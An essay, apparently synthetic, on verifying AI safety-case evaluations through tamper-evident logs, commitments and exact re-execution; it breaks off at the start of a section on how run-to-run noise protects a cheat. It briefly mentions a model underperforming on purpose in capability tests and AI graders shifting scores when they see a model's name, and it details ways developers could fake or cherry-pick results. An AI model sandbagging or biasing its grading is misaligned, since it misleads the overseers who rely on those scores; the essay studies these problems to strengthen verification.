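# Tamper-evident logs and re-run experiments as checks on AI safety evidence

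## What it means to verify an experiment cited in a safety case

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out, step by step, its reasons and evidence for believing that a system can safely be put to a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have used safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers, the UK's AI Security Institute and some AI developers have adopted them for the most capable AI models. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer usually designs the evaluation, runs it on its own machines and reports the score, so a regulator or auditor has little besides the developer's word to rely on. The developer can provide stronger evidence by keeping a tamper-evident log, a record in which an outsider can detect any later change or deletion, or somebody can run the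 evaluation again.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They distinguished this from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof. Checking an experiment is mostly verification in the first, looser sense, although some of the tools do prove narrow facts, such as that a file has not changed. Brundage and colleagues also observed that people outside a developer are often badly placed to compare its conduct with its stated principles, and critics still complain that outsiders cannot check laboratories' findings.

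### Who writes a safety case and who reads it

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following set design rules. After accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems thoroughly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI and gives a safety case four components: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Its sketch of a safety case for an AI model sets the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand or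 more people. The evidence in the sketch includes an evaluation report with the method, the results and the script that ran the test.

The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides. Sometimes the regulator both examines the case and decides. Anyone reading the case should assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. So if a verifier (the auditor, regulator or treaty inspector who checks the report) finds a gap in the records, the developer has to fill it, and the verifier need not prove that anyone hid something.

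Reviewers do not normally redo the developer's work. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed one of the more rigorous methods for safety arguments, describe the assessor's task in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) as review, with the option of commissioning independent analyses. Proposals for regulators or treaty inspectors to secure or re-run safety-case experiments therefore go beyond ordinary practice.

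There is some reason to think AI needs the extra step. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to justify a release by the absence of trouble in tests, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. They warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. If they are right, AI safety cases depend unusually heavily on test results, and one false result does more damage than it would in aviation.

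### From a safety claim down to one score

A safety case connects the claim that a model is "safe enough" to a number in several steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these steps for an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks even without safeguards. The top claim is that release poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this claim down into specific risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI system lets a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

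Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. The developer sets a threshold, ideally from experiments with people of known skill, and then runs the model. The argument ultimately rests on a claim that a single experiment can confirm or refute, such as that the model did not score above the apprentice's baseline.

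The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A developer reports that its model solved 18 of 100 tasks in a dangerous-capability test, and its safety case requires fewer than 20. If the model had solved two more tasks, it would not have met the requirement.

### Two claims about one result

A safety case needs two separate claims about that 18. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, evidence enters an argument in two steps. The lowest step, "evidence incorporation", justifies a claim about "something measured". A further step connects that claim to one about "something useful". Their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), describes the first claim as stating what the evidence is and the second as stating what it means. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) includes evidence incorporation in a small set of standard argument blocks derived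 from the structure of real cases.

In the invented example, the measured claim is that this model solved 18 of these 100 tasks with this harness, which is the code around the model that handles prompts, tools, limits and scoring during an evaluation. The useful claim is that the model is too weak to give an attacker dangerous help.

A useful claim can be false even when the measured claim beneath it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a wartime example. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and it had counted bullet holes on those that returned: 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. Because the sample included only surviving planes, the figures showed where a plane could be hit and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes. Re-counting the holes would not have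 exposed the mistake of treating the higher count as a reason to armour the fuselage.

AI evaluations have the same weakness. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that must hold for a low score to be evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. Failure at the proxy tasks must imply failure at the dangerous ones. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which they may miss because their prompting is weak or the model underperforms on purpose. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. In each of these cases, the 18 is genuine but may not show that the model is safe.

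The measured claim can fail in its own ways. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example in which a sound test needs a sound oracle (the means of judging whether an outcome is correct), a sound procedure, and proof that the software under test is the actual software. There must also be evidence that nothing else threatens the test. For an AI evaluation, the oracle is the scoring code, the procedure is the rest of the harness, and the "actual software" is the model that the developer means to release. In the same example, the developer validated the oracle thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Without further evidence, that validation does not show that the oracle is sound for the changed requirements.

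### Evidence about the evidence

A verifier needs a reason to trust the record before accepting the measured claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, include this in the evidence incorporation step. They put a claim that the evidence is trustworthy beside the evidence that purports to show X. The developer might support that claim with good process, competent people, configuration management and security. This supporting evidence needs support too, and they warn in their diagram that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". In the invented example, the run record (the stored account of a run, with its model version, settings, inputs, outputs, tool calls and scores) supports the 18. An access log supports the run record, and somebody has to vouch for the access log.

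Where the regress stops depends partly on the reviewer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that a reviewer who trusts the party making the case may accept a bare statement where another would demand documents. A treaty inspector examining a rival state's laboratory has almost no such trust. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general rule, which is to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

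Even with logs and re-runs, the verifier must still trust something. But the argument then ultimately depends on the mathematics of the log or on a computer that the verifier owns, which is a better basis than the developer's good faith.

A formula from wartime codebreaking, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence, makes the gain visible. For a claim C and evidence E, the weight is

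log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

the logarithm of how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let C be "the model scored below 20" and E "the developer reports a score below 20", and take some invented probabilities. If the report would appear 99% of the time when C is true and 50% of the time when C is false, the weight in base-10 logarithms is about 0.3. Suppose a check lets only 1% of false reports through. The weight rises to 2. If the developer would report a passing score whatever happened, the weight is close to zero, however impressive the report looks. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into such formulas, and rightly, since nobody knows them. The useful part is having to ask how easily the same report could have appeared if the claim were false.

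Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated that each component in a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case would need 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. A single component at 90% would limit the whole to 90%, even if the other six were certain. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. Confidence might be higher if several different lines of argument supported the same claim, but a safety case that rests on one unchecked score lacks that support.

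### Five questions for a verifier

For any result in a safety case, a verifier can ask:

1. Is the record unchanged since its creation? The run record might read 20 on Monday and 18 on Friday. A tamper-evident log addresses exactly this, but an entry that was false on Monday remains false, and unchanged.
2. Is it complete? An intact record of one run is silent about any other runs that the developer left out.
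3. Did it come from the stated model and test? A file of outputs does not by itself show which model produced them. An older, weaker version could have sat the test.
4. Does running the work again give the same result? This depends on what "again" and "the same" mean.
5. Does the result support the safety claim? This is Wald's question, and a perfect record does not settle it.

An experiment can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A developer could satisfy a verifier on the first four questions and still have measured something irrelevant. A well-designed test whose record was lost may have given the right answer, but nobody outside the developer can now tell.

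### Re-execution, repeat and replication

People use "reproduce" for at least three activities, and a mismatch means something different in each.

Re-execution means running the same computation again on the same inputs. The verifier runs the model using its weights (the numbers that training produced) and the recorded prompts, settings and random choices. The verifier then compares the new output with the old, piece by piece, to find out whether the recorded computation took place. Any mismatch needs explaining, unless the hardware introduces small differences.

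A repeat is a fresh run of the same evaluation with new random choices, so the verifier expects only a score that is statistically compatible with the original. Models commonly pick their words partly at random, so a model that solved 18 tasks on Tuesday may solve 21 on Wednesday without anyone having made a mistake. If the safety case's threshold falls between those scores, the case would pass on one day and fail on the other. That is a problem for the developer, but also a sign that the threshold doesn't allow for random variation.

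In a replication, another team tests the same claim with a new experiment, writing its own tasks and building its own harness to see whether the model could help an attacker. If that team finds a dangerous ability, the original 18 may still be an accurate count of what happened, but the claim it was used to support is weaker. Replication is the only one of these activities that can catch a badly chosen set of tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether the first developer reported honestly.

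### Error, negligence, selection and fabrication

A wrong number can reach a safety case with or without anyone's intent, and the check that works depends on how it got there.

The first case is an honest error. The scoring script rejects two correct answers because each ends in a stray space, so the report gives 18 solved tasks when the model solved 20. A log preserves the mistake. Re-running the experiment with the same script does harm, because it returns 18 again and looks like confirmation. Finding the fault takes a person reading the outputs or a second scoring program written by someone else. Bugs like this are a good reason to let independent reviewers see the transcripts of individual runs, as Goemans and colleagues want.

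Negligence can produce the same 18. Suppose a tool that the model needed crashed during a dozen tasks, and no one at the developer looked at the error messages in the run record. A verifier who reads the record will find the crash, but also needs to find out who was supposed to review the run and what they did with the warnings. A team that ignored warnings once has probably ignored others, so the finding makes its other results less credible too.

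Selective reporting can mislead even when every document is authentic. Suppose a developer runs a test five times, gets scores of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 23, and submits only the 18. Re-executing the submitted run confirms that score exactly. New runs would tend to score above 18, which would hint at selection, but chance could explain a few higher scores. The verifier therefore needs to check that the developer reported every run. Before the first run, the developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the test plan without revealing it. Afterwards, the verifier compares the plan with a count of runs from a source the developer does not control. The same check covers cases where the developer discards tasks as "broken" after seeing which ones the model solved.

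Fabrication means that the described experiment never gave the reported result. Someone may have typed in the 18 or invented the outputs behind it. A log that the fabricator kept from the beginning shows only that the invented data is old. Re-execution is most effective against this kind of fabrication, because invented outputs are very unlikely to match what the model computes. A more careful fabricator would run a weaker model and record the stronger model's name. Those outputs are real, and they will match on re-execution if the developer also hands over the weaker model's weights. To catch this, the verifier has to establish that the tested weights are those of the model the developer intends to release.

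## Mathematical proof: what a tamper-evident log guarantees

The first of a verifier's five questions, whether the record is unchanged since its creation, has the firmest answer. A verifier can settle it almost completely with mathematical tools that cryptographers built to date documents and protect computer logs, long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

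A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) sets out the property that matters most here, which is that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Such a pair, called a collision, must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. But the best general method of finding one for a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts. A computer that made a trillion trillion attempts a second would need roughly eleven million years. So if a verifier notes the hash of a run record on Monday and the developer's file still gives that hash on Friday, it is the same file.

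A developer can digitally sign a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly those bytes. The signature alone does not show whether the file's contents are true or when the person signed it.

A hash can also serve as a commitment, but it needs some care. If the developer publishes the hash of "18", a curious reader can hash every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The developer therefore picks a long random string r, called a salt, and publishes

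c = H(r || 18),

where || means that the two pieces are joined end to end. Later the developer reveals r and the 18, and anyone can recompute c. To pass the same c off as a commitment to 17, the developer would need a collision.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose using this on evaluation scores. In their pilot, AI models graded other models' answers with and without knowing which model had written them, and some graders changed their scores when they saw the name. The pilot had only 58 questions and tested many pairs of models, so a few of the shifts are probably due to chance. Under the proposal, a grader publishes a salted hash of its score before it learns the name. This fixes only the order of the two published events, so it can't rule out that an operator privately told the grader the name beforehand.

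### The hash chain

A run record has many entries, and a hash chain ties them together. If e_i is the i-th entry, the chain's value after that entry is

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i),

with h_0 a fixed string of zeros. Suppose the log of the invented evaluation has one entry for each of its 100 tasks. Then h_1 depends on the first entry, h_2 on the first two, and h_100 on all of them in order. If the developer changes entry 40 from "solved" to "failed", h_40 changes, then h_41, and so on up to h_100. A verifier who kept the original h_100 will notice.

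The developer could alter an entry and still arrive at the same h_100 only by finding a collision, which is a pair of different inputs that hash to the same output. If two different lists of 100 entries end in the same hash, comparing them step by step from the end must reveal a step where the inputs differ but the outputs agree. Kao (2026) formalizes this in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, showing that the chance of producing two different lists with the same final hash is at most n times the chance of finding a collision, where n is the length of the longer list.

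Kao's proof works for lists of equal length but has a gap when the lengths differ. Someone who knew an input that hashes to the starting zeros could add entries at the front and keep the same final hash without a collision. Nobody is known to have such an input for a good hash function, and a developer can close the gap by signing the number of entries along with the final hash.

Haber and Stornetta first proposed linking records in this way, with a laboratory notebook in mind. A notebook's pages are numbered and sewn in, and the scientist leaves none blank, so a later insertion or removal leaves traces. A digital file has no such traces, so the chain supplies them. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) still recommends the simple chain for a notebook because it fixes the exact sequence of entries.

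Its proofs can be large. To show that h_100 covers entry 40, the developer has to hand over everything from entry 40 through entry 100. Crosby and Wallach write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a proof about one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Their tree-based prototype, from 2009, needed 3 kilobytes.

### The Merkle tree

The tree takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who used it in 1980 for a directory of public keys. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, until one value remains. With eight entries:

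```
a1 = H(e1)         a2 = H(e2)         ...        a8 = H(e8)
b1 = H(a1 || a2)   b2 = H(a3 || a4)   b3 = H(a5 || a6)   b4 = H(a7 || a8)
c1 = H(b1 || b2)   c2 = H(b3 || b4)
R  = H(c1 || c2)
```

The last value, R, is the root. Changing any entry changes every hash on the path from it up to R. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with a tree of four records.

Suppose a verifier holds R and wants to know whether e3 is in the log. The developer sends e3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of just three hashes: a4, b1 and c2. The verifier then does the following:

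1. Hash e3 to get a3.
2. Hash a3 with a4 to get b2.
3. Hash b1 with b2 to get c1.
4. Hash c1 with c2, and compare the result with R.

If the result equals R, e3 is the third entry under that root. The verifier does not see the other seven entries, which helps when they contain dangerous material.

Bayer and colleagues calculated that the proof for a log with N entries needs log2 N hashes, rounded up. Each doubling of the log therefore adds one hash. The proof needs 3 hashes for 8 entries, 7 for 100 and 20 for a million. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes.

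A secure design hashes entries slightly differently from pairs of hashes. Otherwise a developer could present the joined string a1 || a2 as an entry.

### Proving that a log has only grown

A log grows during an evaluation, so its root keeps changing. Each time, the developer signs and issues a statement called a signed tree head, which contains the current root, the number of entries and usually the time. The verifier needs to know that a later root covers the same early entries as an earlier root.

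A consistency proof shows that a log's earlier entries have not changed as the log has grown. In Crosby and Wallach's worked example, a verifier holds the root from when the log had three entries and the root from when it had seven. The developer sends a pruned tree with one hash for each of the pairs 1–2 and 5–6, and one for each of entries 3, 4 and 7. The verifier recomputes the old root by treating everything after entry 3 as empty, then recomputes the new root from all the hashes. Both calculations use the same hashes for the first three entries, so if the results match the two roots the verifier holds, those entries have not changed. A developer who had altered entry 2 in between would need a hash for the first pair that fitted both roots, which would require a hash collision.

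Logging requires little computation. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. An evaluation of 100 tasks might produce a few thousand events in all.

### Dates and disappearing keys

The time in a tree head comes from the developer's own clock. To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends the root, but not the entries, to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result.

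Haber and Stornetta worried that a timestamping service might collude with its client, and they proposed two defenses. The first puts every request into a hash chain, so a back-dated certificate would have to fit between certificates that other clients already hold. The second uses the document's hash to choose k witnesses at random from a large pool. If a fraction ε of the pool is dishonest, a forger needs about (1/ε)^k attempts to get a hash that selects only dishonest witnesses. With a tenth of the pool dishonest and 20 witnesses, that is about 10^20 attempts.

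A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time, so it is evidence against back-dating. To show that something happened after a certain time, the record must contain a fact that nobody could have predicted before then. In an evaluation, a verifier could send the developer a fresh random number and require the model's random choices to derive from it, so that the developer could not have produced the outputs before receiving the number.

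A timestamp may also become unreliable over time, because somebody could break its hash function. Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing an old certificate with a stronger method before that happens. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected them, explaining that the new timestamp must cover both the document and its certificate. Otherwise, a forger could exploit the broken hash to swap the document. A safety case may matter for as long as people use the model, so its records may well need to be renewed this way.

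Someone may also break into the logging computer and steal its keys. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that prevents such a thief from forging earlier entries. The machine starts with a secret key A_0, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute a keyed checksum for each entry, then hashes that key to get the next one, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases the old key. A thief who breaks in after entry 60 finds only the key for entry 61, and cannot reverse the hash to recover the key needed to forge entry 40. The thief can delete old entries, but the trusted computer will detect the gap when the two machines next communicate.

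Cryptographers call this property forward security. Bellare and Yee gave it a general treatment in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998). They based it on pseudorandom number generators and included audit logs as an application.

Forward-secure keys work well against an outside hacker, or an employee who gains access halfway through an evaluation, but they are less useful against the developer. Their security depends on the machine being trustworthy at the start and erasing its old keys. A dishonest developer would keep a copy of A_0 and could rewrite everything. Crosby and Wallach assumed that nobody ever trusts the logger, which is closer to a regulator's position, so they had to rely on outsiders who keep checking the log.

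### The guarantee and its assumptions

If a verifier holds an authentic root for the first n entries, it can detect any different entries the developer later presents under that root.

This holds as long as nobody can find collisions in the hash function, the verifier has received the right root and kept it somewhere the developer cannot reach, and somebody asks for the proofs. On the last condition, Crosby and Wallach write that if the logger knows nobody will audit an entry, the log is by definition not tamper-evident for that entry.

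The hashes alone tie the log's entries to its root. The signature has the smaller role of stopping the developer from claiming that somebody else made up the root.

If the developer destroys the whole log, the verifier can use its 32-byte root to prove that something is missing, but not to recover the transcripts. Under the rule that a reader assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise, that loss should count against the developer.

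### Where the guarantee stops

The mathematics of a tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals the record of an AI agent's run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Committing to the test plan before the run is a partial remedy. It stops the developer from choosing a convenient scoring rule after seeing the answers, and any invented outputs must fit the tasks, settings and scorer already fixed. A developer may still succeed in faking the outputs, but the verifier has a definite test to re-run.

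Omitted whole runs are harder to deal with, such as the four higher-scoring runs that a developer left out to report an 18. Software can also leave gaps that nobody intended. NovaFabric recorded every model call that its test scenarios should have produced, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that those scenarios had declared.

To make missing runs detectable, the developer can register each run with the verifier, under the next number in a sequence, before it starts. If run 3 is later left out, the gap between runs 2 and 4 reveals the omission. Similarly, in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a machine announces each new log to the trusted computer at the start, so an attacker cannot later claim that the log never existed. A developer can still skip registration, so the verifier also needs computing records from someone else. Suppose one run takes 40 chip-hours and the register shows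 one run, but the cloud provider billed 200 chip-hours for the job. The developer would then need to explain the other 160. This check is much weaker if the developer owns the data centre and keeps the usage records itself, or if the extra 160 hours are too few to notice among the millions that a training project uses.

The log also doesn't protect entries until a root that covers them has been sent outside the developer's control. If the developer publishes a root every midnight and the evaluation takes two hours, the developer can run it several times during the day and delete the bad results before publishing. More frequent publication shortens this window. Schneier and Kelsey let the designer set the interval, and say that a machine should report to the trusted computer more often if it is more likely to be compromised. In an evaluation, sending the root after every task takes little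 effort. It also takes advantage of what Haber and Stornetta call "tamper-unpredictable" documents, where nobody knows at the time of writing which ones will later be inconvenient. After task 40, the developer does not yet know whether the final score will be 18 or 23, and so has less reason to lie about task 40.

Finally, a developer can keep two logs, showing a regulator one in which the model solved 18 tasks and an independent auditor another in which it solved 20. Each log has valid signatures and passes every inclusion and consistency check, so a reader who sees only one log can never detect this "split view". Kao calls the hash-chain property above "non-equivocation", but it only prevents one final hash from standing for two lists, and a developer can still sign two final hashes.

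The remedy is for readers to compare tree heads. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots are alone enough to prove misconduct. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors exchange tree heads, or that the logger publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Bayer and colleagues proposed a daily newspaper advertisement, which many libraries would keep on microfilm.

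A more convenient arrangement uses witnesses, outside parties who sign a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If there are five witnesses and a verifier requires signatures from at least three, any two groups of three share a member, so a split view needs at least one witness who signed both versions. Requiring four signatures raises that minimum to three dishonest witnesses. In general, with n witnesses and t required signatures, at least 2t − n witnesses must cheat. The witnesses therefore need to be independent of the developer and of one another, so using five subsidiaries of one company would add no protection. Developers could also act as witnesses for their rivals. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines enter their current hashes in each other's logs, so that rewriting one log means rewriting several.

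### Committing to the 100-task test

For the invented evaluation, the developer would commit to three sets of material.

- **Before the run:** the model's weights, the 100 tasks with their answers, the harness including the scoring code, the settings, the number of attempts per task, the planned number of runs, the rule for excluding a broken task, and the threshold of 20. The developer registers the run under its number and has a witness sign the root.
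- **During the run:** the start of each task, the full transcript, tool calls and error messages, any retry, and the score. The developer sends a new root to the witnesses after each task.
- **After the run:** the total, every exclusion with its reason, the number of runs that started and finished, and a closing entry. The safety case cites the final root.

The developer can arrange the salted hashes of the tasks in a Merkle tree, then open ten tasks for a spot check and keep the other ninety secret.

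| What the developer does | Does the verifier catch it? |
|---|---|
| Changes two tasks from "solved" to "failed" after the run | Yes, the old root no longer matches |
| Replaces a task after seeing the answers | Yes, the task differs from the committed one |
| Tightens the scoring code so that the score falls from 20 to 18 | Yes, if the verifier compares the code with the committed version |
| Drops three solved tasks as "broken" | Yes, the log still contains them, and the exclusion rule shows whether the reason was valid |
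| Abandons a registered run at 23 and starts another | Yes, the run number has no closing entry |
| Runs the test secretly without registering it | Only if independent computing records reveal it |
| Commits to one model's weights but runs a weaker model | No, unless someone re-executes the run or hardware vouches for it |
| Types in invented transcripts as the run proceeds | No, for the same reason |

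The secret run is the most troublesome of these because it can happen before the commitment. A developer could privately try a dozen harnesses, find one in which the model does badly, and then commit to it, and every later check would pass. A commitment made before the run is therefore stronger evidence if the verifier chooses some of the tasks or settings, or adds a few tasks that the developer has never seen.

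### Certificate Transparency

The largest practical test of these methods is in website security. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a certain key belongs to that address. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs for certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to come with signed promises from log operators that the certificate is in their logs or soon will be.

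Public certificate logs have exposed serious misconduct. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more, and Symantec then added 164 certificates for 76 domains and another 2,458 for unregistered domains. Symantec's internal review had missed most of the problem, and an outsider using a public log corrected it within weeks. After further discoveries in 2017, the main browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

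The logs have failed as well. In 2016 Google's Aviator log missed its 24-hour deadline for adding certificates, and Google froze it. In 2020 attackers used a flaw in server-management software to reach the machine that held the signing key for a log run by DigiCert, another certificate authority, which had to treat the key as stolen. A year later a single flipped bit, probably a hardware fault, corrupted a hash in a different DigiCert log. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, so it could not repair the log without contradicting its own signature. An outside monitor spotted the mismatch, and the log stopped accepting certificates. The mathematical check exposed the corruption but could not show whether it was accidental or fraudulent. A regulator who relies on evaluation logs will need a procedure for handling accidental corruption and more than one copy of each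 log.

Monitoring has been the weak point. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare offers its customers alerts based on these logs. Yet it learned of the problem only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed.

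Google's documentation on tamper-evident logs separates checks that every client can and should make, such as whether an entry is included, from full audits, which require the entire dataset and fall to a few dedicated auditors. *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log*, a guide from Transparency.dev, a community that promotes these systems, warns that "often people just put everything in the log and stop there". It advises deciding in advance who will verify the contents.

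False entries would be harder to detect in an AI evaluation log than in Certificate Transparency. A website's owner has a strong reason to look for false certificates and can recognise them easily, knowing which certificates were ordered. No one outside the developer has comparable knowledge with which to check a reported score of 18. A public log of evaluations, including the kind some prototypes use to publish audits, would need a paid monitor with access to the transcripts and the skill to read them.

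### When an entry becomes binding

A developer's software may report that it has logged an entry when the entry exists only in the computer's working memory. If the power fails before the entry is saved to permanent storage, the entry is lost, and a dishonest operator could cause the failure deliberately. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines this interval in a prototype that records the decisions of an AI system's policy filter.

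For each decision, the prototype returns a signed receipt that identifies the record and shows its sequence number and whether it is durable. In the fast mode, the software hands the record to the operating system without waiting for the disk, and the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. In the two slower modes, the software waits for the storage system to confirm that it has saved the data before it returns the receipt. If a write fails, the prototype stops to prevent a gap in the sequence.

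On one Apple computer, with four threads and short prompts, the fast mode handled about 27,193 requests a second, and full synchronisation handled about 244. The median wait rose from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds. That would slow a busy chatbot badly, but it hardly matters for a safety evaluation, where 10,000 log entries would take about 41 seconds in a test that may run for hours. A verifier could therefore reasonably insist on durable receipts for every entry.

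The measurements come from one researcher using one machine, and they exclude network delays. Beshane openly acknowledges that the released code for an earlier version of the system did not reproduce its published performance claims. The new version drops the earlier version's proof circuit, and Beshane notes that a receipt does not prove that any model ran.

The developer may also be able to take back an entry after it has been durably written. Beshane's prototype does not stop the holder of the signing key from keeping two versions of the log, suppressing records before sealing them under a signed root, or restoring an older copy of the whole directory. A verifier who holds a receipt for an entry can check for this by demanding the matching record and a proof that the log includes it. Until the verifier has that receipt, or a witness has signed a root that covers the entry, the developer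 can restore an earlier copy of the disk and run the 100 tasks again.

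## Laboratory experiments: re-executing a model's computation exactly

Re-execution can show that the model named in a tamper-evident log wrote the transcripts, which the log alone cannot establish. This check would be routine for most software, because the same program returns the same output when given the same input. Re-running a language model often produces a different output, even when the developer is honest. Research on re-execution therefore has to explain the small differences between honest runs, and then either remove them or distinguish them from cheating.

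### Why identical requests give different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text on different runs, although it should produce the same text every time.

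The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1234, rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, which rounds to **1230**.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to **1240**.

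Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes an example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A model's computation consists largely of long sums, which a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, divides among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's outputs vary because the order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. It considers the common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, mostly wrong for language models. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got exactly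 the same result every time, because the software adds in a fixed order for a given batch size. A large batch lets each core work through whole sums alone, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control.

The chip and the software version matter too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared the values inside several open models, or the resulting token probabilities, while changing one condition at a time:

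| What differs between the two runs | Computed values |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the individual card (two A100 GPUs from different cloud companies) | Identical |
| Chip: H100 or H200, from the same generation | Identical |
| Chip: A100 or H100, from different generations | Different |
| NVIDIA's CUDA software: version 12.8 or 12.9, on an A100 | Identical |
| NVIDIA's CUDA software: version 11.8 or 12.1, on an A100 | Different by 1–5% |
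| Batch size | Usually different, but identical when the model reads a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens |
| Number of chips (one, two or four) that hold successive layers of the model | Identical |

Most such differences are too small to change the next token, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two answers differ in one token, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers tend to diverge further. Long tasks for AI agents involve many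 near-ties, which is one reason whole evaluations vary from run to run.

### How the noise protects a cheat

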